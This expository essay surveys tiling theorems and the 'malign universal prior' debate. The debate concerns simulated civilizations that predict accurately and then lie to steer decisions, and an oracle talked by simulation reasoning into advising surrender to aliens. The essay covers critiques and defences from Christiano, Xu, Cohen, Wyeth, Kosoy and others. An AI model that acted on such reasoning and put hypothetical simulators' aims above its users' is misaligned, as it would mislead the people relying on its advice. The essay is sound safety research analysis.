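*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) returns to tiling with agents that maximize expected utility. It builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. The Löbian obstacle stops an agent from proving that its later choices will be good, but an agent that only has to expect them to be good doesn't need that proof.

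Under certain assumptions, an updateless agent provably never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself. In the simplest case, the agent chooses its whole policy at once. If its reward depends only on its outward behaviour, any policy that includes self-modification has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without it, so the result follows almost immediately. But no realistic agent could work out every future decision in advance.

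The more interesting theorem covers an agent that makes each decision separately and knows only that its later choices will follow the same rule. This comes closer to trusting a successor whose actions one can't predict. It requires several assumptions:

- Each self-modification changes the agent's response to only one observation.
- The agent's decisions don't undermine one another. If it believes that it will choose badly later, it may have a reason to take control of that choice now.
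- The agent values its later choice at least as highly as the best option it can now identify, even if it doesn't know which option it will choose.

Demski and colleagues consider the last assumption rather strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The theorem also assumes that the agent can reason about its own expectations without contradiction, which logical inductors might help it do.

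For that to work, the agent must be able to use its starting beliefs without being bound by the bad ones. Demski and colleagues propose that it should act as if it had updated whenever its choice has little effect on the possibilities it has ruled out. Suppose a predictor flips a coin, asks the agent for $10 on heads, and pays it $100 on tails if it would have paid on heads. The agent has seen earlier flips and learned how biased the coin is. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those same flips, the agent should use what it has learned and pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the flips it saw and pay as if the coin were fair.

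This idea is harder to apply to an agent that learns by calculating, because a new calculation isn't a clear-cut observation like a coin flip. Eisenstat has modified logical inductors so that their changes of belief can be interpreted as Bayesian updates, which provides a substitute for observations. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this and a few other conditions would be enough for a tiling theorem, but they have not proved one for an agent that uses a logical inductor.

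## Could simulated agents control the predictions of Solomonoff induction?

Simulated agents might be able to control some of Solomonoff induction's predictions, but nobody has proved that they could. The universal prior gives weight to every program, including short programs that compute whole universes. If intelligent beings evolved in such a universe, they might work out how the program turns events around them into predictions. They could then make its predictions accurate for a long time and false when it mattered. Researchers call a prior malign if beings inside its hypotheses can steer its predictions for their own ends.

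Paul Christiano made this argument in a blog post in 2016. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments* lists ten posts about it from 2018 to 2025. One of them, *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?* (2024), objects to the argument on computability grounds, but most of the disagreement is over how many bits each part of the scenario would add to a program.

### Christiano's argument

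In Christiano's example, people record a sequence of bits from a camera and use Solomonoff induction to predict the bits that come next. They rely on these predictions for economically significant decisions. His argument has six steps:

1. A very short program can compute a large universe with simple laws. The universal prior ignores running time, so the program can keep going until intelligent life evolves and spreads. Christiano guessed that Turing machines with only two to four internal states might be enough.
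2. To make predictions, the program also needs an output rule, which reads a string of bits out of the universe. In a world made of cells, the rule might report the state of one cell at regular intervals.
3. The inhabitants discover that their physics is simple and realize that their universe has weight in the universal prior. They look for the simplest output rules and take control of whatever those rules would read.
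4. They work out where in other possible universes somebody uses the universal prior for an important decision, and what data that person has.
5. They send out accurate predictions of those data. Programs that predict wrongly drop out, so theirs gains weight.
6. When an important decision depends on the next prediction, they send a false one that leads to a result they want.

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) gives an example of a decision the inhabitants would want to influence. If people use the universal prior to choose which program to write and run next, the inhabitants could get them to write one that serves the inhabitants' values, or even one that recreates the inhabitants.

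Humans could in principle do the same. Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe and, every hour starting in 2100, outputs a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. By moving the iron, we could decide what this program predicts. But the program is too complicated to have much weight, so we would do better to look for a simpler output rule.

Xu argues that a program that predicts well and then lies needs no extra bits for the lie, because the program contains only the physics and the output rule, and the inhabitants come up with the plan to lie themselves.

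### Comparing the lengths of two programs

The argument works only if the detour through another universe gives a shorter program than a direct description of the camera's data. Xu compares the detour to a made-up version of Python in which every letter outside quotation marks has to appear ten times in a row. The shortest way to write almost any program in this language is to write one command that runs ordinary Python, then put the rest in quotation marks. The command adds a fixed length, but the code in quotation marks doesn't need repeated letters.

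Xu used the Game of Life to estimate the length of a program that simulates another universe. Programmers have written the game's rules in as few as 6 bytes. He allowed 8 more for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for an output rule, for a total of 16, and gave a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes (80 to 8,000 bits). He thought the data would contain at least a megabyte of information by the time they showed that someone was using a particular version of the universal prior to make an important decision. His figures are guesses. Xu doesn't show, for instance, that any 8-byte pattern would lead to intelligent life.

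The gap between 1,000 bytes and a megabyte looks decisive, but the two figures measure different things. The direct program and the indirect one both have to account for the megabyte of data, so what matters is the difference between their total lengths. The numbers in this comparison are invented:

| Part of the hypothesis | Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics and starting conditions | 400 bits | 200 bits |
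| Rule for reading out the data | 600 bits | 50 bits |
| Inhabitants decide to try | none | 10 bits |
| Inhabitants choose this camera as a target | none | 40 bits |
| Total | 1,000 bits | 300 bits |

The direct program needs a long output rule because it has to pick out one camera on one planet and describe how its signals become bits. The inhabitants can use whichever output rule is easiest to describe and control.

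The last two penalties are reductions in weight, not extra instructions in a program. If the inhabitants of only one in 1,024 such universes try to influence the prior, those universes have 1/1,024 of the weight, which has the same effect as 10 extra bits. If the inhabitants divide their efforts among about a trillion targets, each target gets about 2^(−40) of the weight.

With these numbers, the indirect hypothesis has 2^700 times the weight of the direct one, and the inhabitants control the predictions almost completely. If the indirect hypothesis were 700 bits longer instead, the inhabitants would have practically no influence. Even a difference of 10 bits gives the shorter hypothesis 99.9% of the two hypotheses' combined weight.

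*Summary of the Acausal Attack Issue for AIXI* attributes the inhabitants' advantage partly to the bridge rule, which connects a physical world to an agent's percepts. The direct program has to specify this rule. The inhabitants also have to find the camera, but they do so by searching simulated universes for places where they could have influence. This search takes very few bits to specify, and the universal prior doesn't count the vast amount of computing it requires.

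### The anthropic update

The result of the invented comparison depends on the 40 bits for choosing a target. Suppose the inhabitants instead tried to predict every possible sequence in proportion to its weight in the universal prior. The camera's data would get only about 2^(−1,000) of their effort, because the shortest direct program for that data takes 1,000 bits. The indirect hypothesis would then take 1,260 bits in all, 260 more than the direct one.

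But the inhabitants gain nothing by predicting events in places where nobody will act on the prediction, so they can restrict themselves to places where somebody uses the universal prior for an important decision. Christiano called this advantage the anthropic update. In the example it saves 960 bits, and the indirect hypothesis would still have the greater weight if choosing the target took fewer than 740 bits.

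The inhabitants can narrow the field further because they can influence only people whose universal machine gives the inhabitants' universe a short program. Xu guessed that between one in a million and one in a billion universes would use such a machine, and that one decision in a thousand would be important enough. Together these restrictions save 30 to 40 bits, less than the 80 needed for even the smallest universe in his range. The inhabitants would have to save the rest by locating the camera in fewer bits than a direct description takes.

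As a possible defence, Xu suggests letting very precise historical data determine the choice of universal machine. Inhabitants who couldn't reconstruct those data wouldn't know which machine had been chosen, so no civilization would have a large advantage. The defence fails if inhabitants of some universes can simulate history precisely enough, or if different civilizations cooperate to cover all the machines.

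The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy would rather remove the bridge rule. Kosoy's theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, has no bridge rule, and Kosoy expects this to eliminate the inhabitants' astronomical advantage. An AI could then protect itself against the remaining malign hypotheses by acting only when it was confident enough. Christiano replied that the inhabitants would still benefit from targeting important decisions. He added that confidence thresholds stop working once malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999% of the weight, which happens when they are about 30 bits shorter than the honest one.

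### What the error bound allows

Solomonoff induction's error bound may not rule out such manipulation. In the invented example, where the direct program is 1,000 bits long, the bound allows up to 1,000 wrong guesses, and the inhabitants may need only one.

That one error can be extreme. The predictor's loss in bits is the base-2 logarithm of one over the probability it gave to the actual data. The direct program limits the total loss to 1,000 bits. While the inhabitants predict accurately, the total stays at or below 300 bits, even if they wait a billion years to lie. When they lie, only the direct program still predicts the truth, and it has 2^(−700) times the weight of theirs. The predictor so gives the truth a probability of about 2^(−700) and loses about 700 bits at once, which brings the total to the 1,000-bit limit.

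The lie eliminates the hypothesis that produced it. Other civilizations may have waited to lie later, and their hypotheses would survive, but all of them together can cause at most 1,000 wrong guesses.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case in which simulated agents could influence what humans do with a single lie. Humans ask the predictor what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. They learn the correct answer only when the year is over, and by then they may have acted on a false one.

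In a review of Xu's essay, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that enough data would solve the problem. In any computable world, no computable method predicts better than Solomonoff induction in the long run, so the simulated agents would eventually be unable to deceive it. Wentworth noted that this guarantee fails when the world depends on the predictor's own output, as it does for AIXI. He therefore expected a good theory of embedded agents to also deal with malign hypotheses.

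Christiano replied that the inhabitants could choose to lie only about important decisions on which nobody gets feedback. He also suspected that replacing Solomonoff induction with a reflective oracle would leave the problem unchanged. Wentworth agreed that feedback was more central to the problem than his own explanation. More data can help only if it includes cases like those the inhabitants plan to lie about.

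Readers had a similar argument in the discussion of Cole Wyeth's 2025 essay *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. One argued that the error bound rules out hypotheses containing agents with their own goals. Another replied that these hypotheses also predict very well on average, and that the agents can choose when to give a wrong prediction. This second reader offered about $400 for an explanation of how the bound could rule such hypotheses out.

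An agent may be easier to manipulate than a predictor, because it may never find out that it was lied to. Wyeth pointed out that a false promise fails when the agent obeys and receives nothing, but a false threat can remain credible for as long as the agent obeys. The inhabitants might therefore be able to keep AIXI obedient with a threat, much as the dogmatic prior does.

### Can the inhabitants know how anyone reads their universe?

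Michael Cohen, who argued that advanced agents would seize their rewards, doubts that the inhabitants could carry out the third step. He pictures their universe as a pattern on the work tapes of a Turing machine that writes its predictions on a separate output tape. The inhabitants can study the physics of the work tapes, but nothing there depends on what the machine has written on the output tape. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, another with the same physics and weight writes a 0.

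Suppose such a machine has ten internal states, an input tape and two work tapes, each using two symbols. It can be in 80 situations, and in each it writes a 0, writes a 1 or writes nothing. Even inhabitants who knew all this would face 3^80 equally likely output rules, or about 10^38. They might build a beacon out of something important to their physics, but they would have no reason to think that thing affected the output. Cohen concluded that sensible beings would have little reason to try to control the output.

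Christiano accepts that the inhabitants can't observe the output rule, but he thinks they only need their signals to match a larger share of the possible rules than the camera does. The rule that reads the camera is one of a vast number, and the people who built the camera weren't trying to make it easy to read. The inhabitants could also try many channels at once, such as arranging star-sized clumps of matter, controlling the highest-energy events in their universe or building a quadrillion cameras.

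Wrong guesses do the simulated agents little harm. If a machine misreads their signal, its output doesn't match the data and it is eliminated, leaving the machines that read the signal correctly. Not knowing whether a signal will come out as 0 or 1 adds one bit to the indirect hypothesis, but it also adds one bit to the direct hypothesis.

Christiano illustrates this with a universe that runs on the Game of Life. A hard drive there would be a complicated pattern spread over many moving cells, so a rule for reading its contents would be long. A rule for reading a single cell over consecutive steps would be much simpler, and a civilization that understood its physics could perhaps control such a cell. He concedes that a simple search might find the camera more easily than an advanced civilization's beacons, because the camera exists earlier in history and has less going on around it, but he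 thinks both effects are small.

This reply seems to answer Cohen's claim that ignorance makes deliberate control impossible. If the inhabitants' signals match one output rule in 2^100 and the camera matches one in 2^600, the inhabitants have a large advantage even though nearly all their guesses are wrong. But nobody has derived fractions like these from a definition of the universal prior.

### A program without inhabitants

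Cohen also argued that a program containing nobody with a reason to lie could use the anthropic update. It would take the universal prior and keep only the sequences on which somebody bases important decisions, which would give it the same advantage as the inhabitants.

Christiano answered that such a program has to include a description of the universal prior, and that even a simple programming language takes more bits to describe within itself than the simplest universes do. Cohen thought the inhabitants would face the same overhead, because their universe has to develop into something that can do the same calculations. He then gave rough estimates, with ranges to show how far he thought an hour's work might move them:

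| Requirement | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed life emerges | 18 bits | 10–50 |
| The output hasn't started yet | 18 bits | 10–30 |
| The inhabitants guess an output rule they can control | 40 bits | 18–150 |
| They decide to target important decisions | 15 bits | 8–35 |
| They decide to lie | 5 bits | 1–12 |
| **Total with inhabitants** | **96 bits** | |
| **Direct program for the update** | **30 bits** | 18–100 |

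By these estimates, the honest program is 66 bits shorter, so it has about 7 × 10^19 times the weight. Christiano suggested a way to manipulate predictions that would take fewer bits. A program could search many universes for the kind of signal a civilization might produce on purpose, and this search would replace the first three requirements. He thought it would almost certainly be easier to describe than a search for important predictors. Cohen agreed that it would save a lot of bits, but his preliminary view was that the two searches differed by only 8 to 15 bits.

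They also disagreed about motives. The last two requirements add up to 20 bits, so only about one civilization in a million would try to mislead anyone. Christiano found this surprisingly low but "not totally indefensible". By the end, they disagreed by perhaps a few dozen bits. That is tiny compared with a megabyte of data, but 30 bits is a factor of a billion, enough to determine whether the inhabitants control almost all of a prediction or almost none of it.

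*Summary of the Acausal Attack Issue for AIXI* considers a universe whose inhabitants only want to predict accurately. Such a universe would save as many bits and do no harm. But specifying an agent with this goal probably takes more bits than specifying physical laws under which agents with other goals evolve. This answers only part of Cohen's objection, because his honest program contains no agents.

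### Would the inhabitants bother?

To find good targets, the inhabitants would have to simulate or otherwise study a huge number of civilizations. They could instead use that computing power for things they value directly. Xu replies that the computing power needed is largely fixed while the number of possible targets is very large, so the search might still be worthwhile.

Christiano points out that they could also use fewer resources on average by deciding at random whether to try. A civilization that tries with a probability of 1% saves 99% of the expected resources and makes its hypothesis only about 7 bits longer. If its hypothesis would otherwise have 1,000 times the weight of the honest one, halving the probability of trying reduces its share of the prediction only from 99.9% to 99.8%.

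Civilizations with opposite aims might cancel one another out. Xu thinks one simple universe would probably dominate any given decision, because a program's weight falls so steeply with its length. If 100 universes had equal influence, each could act with a probability of 1% and so get its way about one time in a hundred, but they would have to cooperate without communicating. Civilizations would also have no reason to try to control predictions if everyone distrusted the universal prior too much to use it.

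Cohen also argued that if the inhabitants think they are being simulated only as long as their output matches the data, they will expect a lie to end their world, so most of them would presumably object to telling one. Christiano replied that nobody has to run the simulation. He was thinking of an AI that reasons about what the universal prior would predict, much as a mathematician reasons about an infinite set. In that case, the inhabitants' universe wouldn't stop when the AI rejected their hypothesis.

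That reply raises a question about decision theory, as Christiano acknowledged. The inhabitants can't cause anything in the other universe, so they have a reason to act only if their choice is connected in the right way with what the AI concludes about them. If no civilization reasoned like this, he wrote, "the whole argument breaks down". He thought the argument would be stronger if the AI simulated the early history of civilizations to see which of them committed to such a policy. A civilization could then influence the AI causally.

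### Predictoria and Adversaria

Wyeth at first rejected Christiano's argument. He called the universe where people use Solomonoff induction Predictoria, and the universe that tries to influence them Adversaria. To people in Predictoria, the malign hypothesis is that Adversaria is simulating their universe. Wyeth thought that adding the simulation made the hypothesis longer without explaining any observation. He also thought that even if the hypothesis were true, nobody could easily foresee how the simulators would intervene. If there were good evidence for such a simulation, he thought it would be reasonable to take the simulators' wishes into account, so he didn't see this as an attack.

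Wei Dai replied with a simplified case in which the two universes have the same laws of physics, P, and differ only in how they start. Adversaria has spread through its universe and runs a trillion copies of Predictoria, each with hidden nanobots that can alter crucial events. The shortest programs have these lengths:

- Real Predictoria: K(P) + K(Predictoria's start | P) + K(pointer to the planet)
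- One simulation: K(P) + K(Adversaria's start | P) + K(pointer to the simulation)

Here K(A | B) is the length of the shortest program that produces A when given B. Adversaria's technology adds no bits, because it develops from the starting conditions. Dai concluded that each simulation would have about as much weight as the real planet, so a trillion of them would together far outweigh it. This assumes that advanced civilizations commonly end up running such simulations.

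Wyeth doesn't accept that a trillion simulations get a trillion times the weight of one. Picking out one item from a trillion takes about 40 bits. If the pointer to each simulation is 40 bits longer for this reason, the trillion simulations together weigh about as much as one simulation would if it were the only one. Dai's conclusion therefore holds only if pointing to one of the simulations takes as few bits as pointing to the real planet.

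They also disagree about what happens as time passes without any intervention. Dai suggested that Adversaria could stop each simulation soon after intervening in it and start another from an untouched copy, so that the simulations wouldn't lose weight relative to the real planet. Wyeth answered that the hypothesis also has to specify when the intervention happens. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so such moments become rarer over time, and Predictoria should eventually learn that it isn't in a simulation of this kind. But the learning could be slow, because any of the first trillion moments takes only about 40 bits to specify. Fear of Adversaria might therefore affect decisions for many years.

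#### Why Wyeth changed his mind

In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth writes that conversations with several researchers at a conference, especially Sam Eisenstat, convinced him that Solomonoff induction fails to account for the fact that anything that reasons about our universe is part of it. We know this, so we aren't surprised that a predictor's data come from a sensor attached to a machine. The universal prior doesn't include this assumption, so under it the inside of a star or a cloud of dust is no less likely a source.

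The direct hypothesis therefore needs bits to specify that the data come from a thinking machine's sensor. The Adversaria hypothesis can leave out most of this information, because Adversaria's inhabitants care only about decision makers. Wyeth originally thought that both hypotheses would need the same number of bits to point to the right planet. He now thinks the question is whether Adversaria's physics takes more extra bits to describe than this shortcut saves, and he doesn't know the answer.

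Wyeth compares the malign hypothesis to an argument that could persuade a Cartesian dualist to believe in God. The argument is that it would be surprising to find oneself a thinking being rather than a rock, unless a thinking being had created the universe and wanted company. Wyeth finds this weak for people but thinks it might have some force for a reasoner that doesn't expect to be part of a physical world.

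#### The obstacles he still sees

Wyeth now says only that the argument "isn't obviously logically flawed". Adversaria still has to meet several demands:

- Its physics has to be simple, and intelligent life has to evolve there. If the program had to describe intelligence explicitly, it could use the same description to point straight to the predictor in Predictoria.
- Life has to evolve fairly early, since very late times may take too many bits to specify. Demski pointed out this difficulty.
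- The inhabitants have to care a great deal about other possible universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake.
- They need enough computing power for many simulations.
- They may have to coordinate with rival universes, though none of them can compute the universal prior exactly.

Predictoria must also be computable, and preferably simple, or Adversaria will need to run far more simulations to include it. The people in Predictoria, or their AI, must be able to work out what Adversaria wants. One reader objected that they couldn't, because a hypothesis about unknown simulators is compatible with any values. Wyeth replied that if there is only one Adversaria, exact Solomonoff induction will predict its values, and that several might push in a common direction even without cooperating.

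Another reader thought a better decision theory might help, since an agent could adopt a policy of never giving in to such simulators. A third reader objected that malign hypotheses don't look malign to the agent that has them, because they are its beliefs about what will happen, and any decision theory has to start from the agent's beliefs. That seems right if the agent can't tell the manipulated beliefs from the others, but an agent that recognized the simulators as simulators might be able to leave them no reason to try to manipulate it.

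Wyeth's own guess is that the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice.

### Steps without a proof

The error bound is a theorem, but most of the remaining steps depend on estimates of length that nobody has derived. No one has found a short program and proved that intelligent life evolves in the universe it computes. Nor has anyone proved how much of the prior's weight belongs to output rules that such life could control, and the claim that civilizations would try to control them is a guess about motives. Wyeth complained about the lack of proofs when he rejected the argument, and he didn't supply any when he later changed his mind.

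The comparison between the direct and indirect hypotheses also has a counting problem, which a commenter on *Summary of the Acausal Attack Issue for AIXI* described as "too many pigeons and not enough holes". There are fewer than 2^301 programs of up to 300 bits, but there could be as many as 2^1,000 agents whose shortest direct descriptions take 1,000 bits, so the short programs can imitate only a tiny fraction of these agents. Christiano's argument works only if the important users of the universal prior are rare enough to fit into that fraction.

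Another commenter suggested a way around this problem for AIXI, whose environment programs receive its actions as input. The inhabitants could watch the actions, infer which agent was sending them and respond accordingly, so one short program could target many agents. But the program has to produce each percept before it sees the next action, so it would have to predict a good deal of the agent's data correctly before the actions revealed much about the agent.

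A reviewer of Xu's essay wanted at least rough estimates of how many short programs contain universes full of goal-directed life and how many contain people who use the universal prior to make decisions. The reviewer added that both groups need universes that allow enormous computations, so the same programs might contain both.

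## Does the malign prior argument reach predictors that could be built?

The malign prior argument might apply to predictors that somebody could build, but nobody has shown that it applies to any particular one. In Christiano's original version, beings inside short programs steer the predictions of Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run. A later version replaces Solomonoff induction with an AI that concludes from general reasoning that it is probably in a simulation. This version avoids most objections about computing power, but it works only if the AI acts on that conclusion rather naively.

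### The computability objection

In 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that the beings in Christiano's argument live in a computable universe. Christiano has them search other universes for people who use the universal prior, but that prior is uncomputable, so no program can simulate someone using it. The people they find must be using a computable procedure that only resembles it. The beings affect the universal prior because their universe has weight in it, but they can't work out which effects they would want. Although they can study the computable procedure, it isn't clear that they affect its predictions.

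One obstacle is that the beings' simulations would fall behind. A procedure that resembles the universal prior has to run many programs, including the one that computes the beings' own universe. When they simulate someone using that procedure, the simulation contains a copy of themselves, which contains another simulation, and so on. Each copy runs more slowly than the one around it, because the computer also has to simulate irrelevant galaxies and all the other programs. Suppose the first copy runs at a thousandth of normal speed. When it reaches year 10, the beings outside are past year 10,000 and can no longer change a signal they sent in year 10.

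The other obstacle is that practical predictors favour fast programs. A program that computes a whole universe before it predicts anything may be short, but it is extremely slow. A useful predictor would give it little weight, or would never run it long enough to get an answer.

### A cheaper predictor inside an expensive one

One reader replied that a manipulator doesn't need to run the procedure it wants to manipulate. It only needs a way of predicting that takes less computing power than the predictor it is part of. If a government recruits ten experts, one of them can guess how the government will decide whom to trust, and exploit this without building a copy of the government. If the other nine try the same thing, the most skilful one wins.

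The reader conceded that a malign program could not gain influence this way in a predictor that already makes the best possible use of its computing power, because no program inside it could do the same job with less computation. Algorithms that people build are rarely so efficient. Christiano makes the related point that an AI is using its resources badly if it finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself. He thinks the malign prior is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases.

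Another reader argued that the beings could sometimes leave a message without simulating anyone. If their universe had an easily described centre, they could put a plaque there, and anyone who ran the program long enough and looked at the centre would read it. But a predictor without enough computing power to run the program that long would give the message no weight, so this method works only against predictors with far more computing power than the universe they simulate.

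Reflective oracles, which can answer questions about programs that consult them, might remove the self-reference problem. A critic replied that a civilization that could foresee its own signal might send the opposite one, which would force the oracle to answer at random and make the message noise. The first reader answered that many situations leave fewer possibilities open. If there are 2^100 possible actions and only two are consistent with the oracle's prediction, the message still carries 99 bits. The critic wanted a formal model before accepting this, but nobody in the discussion had one.

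### An oracle that thinks it is in a simulation

The computability objection matters less if the argument doesn't need Solomonoff induction. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi imagines an AI oracle that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. Humans in a dispute with neighbouring aliens ask it how likely their president is to approve of the outcome in ten years if they go to war, and how likely if they give in to the aliens' demands. By any normal calculation the humans would win the war and the demands are unjust, so war looks better.

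But the oracle also considers that short simulations of an oracle at a turning point in history take little compute. There could be millions of simulated moments like this for every real one, so the oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation. A likely reason to run such simulations is to influence real oracles that reason this way. The oracle then estimates what civilizations generally value and finds that the aliens' values are more typical than the humans'. Most simulators would therefore favour the aliens. They would show the oracle a disappointed president after a war and a satisfied one after a surrender. The oracle therefore tells the humans that surrender is more likely to win approval.

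This oracle only has to make reasonable guesses about other civilizations, and the simulators can live in a universe like ours. Matolcsi therefore considers questions about computability basically irrelevant, along with the question of whether life can arise in very short programs. The universal prior matters only if the universe is infinite, because simulations then can't simply be counted. Weighting them by description length is one possible substitute.

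The argument now depends on how much confidence the oracle assigns to its guesses. One reader found it hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in any argument of this type. Vanessa Kosoy replied that people feel this way because they know so little about other possible civilizations. If only a theory of simulators explained the exact values of physical constants, we might well believe it.

Nostalgebraist raised a different difficulty, that there may be nobody to deceive. If every civilization understands the trick, each would be better off in a world where nobody used it. A reader replied that the victim has to be naive, with a component that estimates where it is and acts on that estimate without allowing for the possibility that somebody manipulated it. The same reader doubted that AI systems developed from language models would work this way.

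### Weighing the stakes

Matolcsi finds two mistakes in the story. One is treating the oracle and the humans as if they had the same reasons for thinking they are simulated. Somebody who only wants to fool an oracle doesn't need to simulate a poor farmer near the border, so the farmer has good evidence that he isn't in that kind of simulation. Making the oracle assume that all the humans exist wouldn't solve the problem, because simulating everyone on Earth would still take few resources compared with what the simulators could gain by influencing the future of a real universe.

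Matolcsi thinks the bigger mistake was to ask for a probability. Suppose the oracle is 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation where only surrender wins approval, and gives the remaining 0.1% to being in the real world, where only war does. With equal stakes, surrender is the better choice by 999 to 1. But if the real decision affects a million times as much as the simulated one, the real case gets a weight of 0.001 × 1,000,000, or 1,000, and the simulated case about 1, so war is better by about 1,000 to 1.

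Matolcsi reasons about his own life in the same way. He thinks he is probably in a short simulation while he is writing about simulations, and that it might end with a thank-you message in the sky. But he would refuse a $100 bet that the message will appear, because the money would be worthless to him if he won.

Jessica Taylor had considered a similar remedy in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. Her predictor knows it is part of a physical world and has to predict what a person in a sealed room will write. Aliens could build "zoos", real planets resembling Earth, and use nanobots there to influence what the person writes. If zoos outnumbered natural Earths, the predictor would expect the aliens' message. Taylor therefore considered giving more weight to places where a predictor's decisions influence more of the universe. A correct measure of importance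 would discount the zoos, since each has little influence. If the designers got the measure wrong, the aliens could give the zoos control over a region of space that the measure overvalued. Taylor and Christiano were both pessimistic about finding the right measure before having a working predictor.

Kosoy replied that an agent with the right utility function doesn't need a separate measure of importance, because it already cares more about decisions with larger effects. But designers may not be able to write that function and may instead have the agent learn its goals by watching people. Simulators could then mislead the agent about whom it is watching. In Kosoy's example, it comes to believe that its teacher is a "muman", a being that pretends to be human but shares the simulators' values. The agent would then judge how much each decision matters by the simulators' values instead of its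 teacher's real ones.

One reader asked why the agent couldn't ignore hypotheses that involve simulators. It would be hard to define those hypotheses precisely enough for a program to recognize them. Kosoy suggested using the fact that a malign hypothesis has to agree with the honest one most of the time, or the data would eliminate it. The agent could learn what its teacher is trying to achieve from the periods when the hypotheses agree, and largely disregard the other periods. It would learn the teacher's intermediate aims, but not necessarily the final ones.

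### Removing the first-person viewpoint

Kosoy thinks the problem arises because a Cartesian agent describes the world from its own viewpoint. Its hypotheses therefore need bridge rules that connect physics to its sensors, and simulators can offer simpler rules. Kosoy thinks this threatens any sufficiently powerful Cartesian agent that prefers simple explanations, and that switching to a speed prior or a neural network wouldn't remove the problem.

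In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy gives a simpler example of the same fault. Somebody throws a towel over an AI's camera, and every pixel goes black. The hypothesis that the laws of physics change whenever this happens is only slightly longer than the hypothesis that they don't, because an all-black image is easy to describe. A physicist would dismiss the longer hypothesis because nothing in physics singles out this camera, but a Cartesian agent has to take it more seriously.

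In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel propose hypotheses that describe the world from no particular viewpoint. Each is a joint belief about the history of the physical universe and the outputs of programs. The agent knows its own source code and looks for it in the universe the hypothesis describes. If that universe runs the code on some input, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will observe that input.

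A mathematical operation called the bridge transform determines which programs a universe runs. To test whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent supposes first that its program responds to a red room by raising the left hand, and then that it responds by raising the right. If the hypothesis describes completely different universes in the two cases, the universe is running the program on that input. If the universes are the same, the agent has no reason to think the program is running on that input. If the descriptions partly overlap, the amount of overlap determines the probability that it is.

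This comparison needs uncertainty about what programs output to be represented as a set of probability distributions. With a single distribution, the bridge transform would imply, more or less, that every program is always running. Infra-Bayesianism uses such sets, which are much like the credal sets that Wyeth and Hutter used for missing probability, and judges each policy by the worst distribution in the set.

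A physicalist agent locates itself by its code, so the honest hypothesis no longer needs a long bridge rule. The number of copies of the agent that see the same thing also makes no difference, and Kosoy argues that this number has no clear meaning. For example, if a computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors, it is unclear whether it is running one copy of an AI or two. Without a clear count of copies, an oracle like Matolcsi's couldn't conclude that it was simulated just because simulations outnumber real oracles.

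Kosoy conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree. If so, an AI couldn't become convinced it was in a simulation while its users had good reason to think otherwise. Nobody has proved this. Kosoy and Appel worked out the theory's basic mathematical properties but did not prove that their agent learns faster or makes fewer mistakes than a Cartesian one.

The theory also restricts what an agent can want. Under its monotonicity principle, roughly, a universe that runs more computations is never worse. If an agent cares only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room, then seeing both must be at least as good as seeing one, and seeing one at least as good as seeing neither. An agent that cares only about its own experiences must therefore regard death as the worst possible outcome, but many people think some lives are worse than death. In the discussion of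 *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy calls this the strongest objection to the theory and says that every known solution requires accepting something strange.

Another researcher doubted that programmers would have enough control over a learning system's hypotheses to build physicalism into it. Kosoy suggests that some Cartesian agents might discover physicalism by themselves. AIXI couldn't, because the hypothesis has to include the agent's own source code, and AIXI's would be infinitely long.

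### Speed priors and limits on programs

A speed prior gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Daniel Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016) define one that a computer can calculate. They prove that it can learn to predict any random process whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the data. The prior itself takes much longer to calculate, and their upper limit on that time is doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

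Such a prior would penalize a program that simulates a universe, but Taylor doubts that it would stop the manipulation. A hypothesis could reason abstractly about whether Earth is in a zoo, as Matolcsi's oracle reasons about simulators, without simulating anything in detail. Suppose a prior charges one bit for every doubling of the running time. With invented numbers, the hypotheses might compare as follows:

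| Hypothesis | Program length | Steps | Charge for time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest prediction | 1,000 bits | 2^40 | 40 bits | 1,040 bits |
| Full simulation of another universe | 900 bits | 2^400 | 400 bits | 1,300 bits |
| Abstract reasoning about simulators | 950 bits | 2^50 | 50 bits | 1,000 bits |

The penalty makes the full simulation's weight negligible, but abstract reasoning still has 2^40 times the weight of the honest hypothesis. One reader objected that an abstract reasoner would still have to simulate the aliens to know what they would say. This objection holds if the message depends on details of the aliens' history, but less clearly if the reasoner can infer from general principles what most aliens would want.

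Another option is to consider only programs below a certain length that finish within fixed limits on time and memory. Lucius Bushnaq's *From SLT to AIT* (2025) proves that the total expected loss of this kind of induction is at most the loss of any program within the limits, plus the length of that program. If a 10,000-bit program within the limits predicts well, the method's total expected loss is at most 10,000 bits higher, however much data arrives. The bound doesn't assume that future data will resemble the training data.

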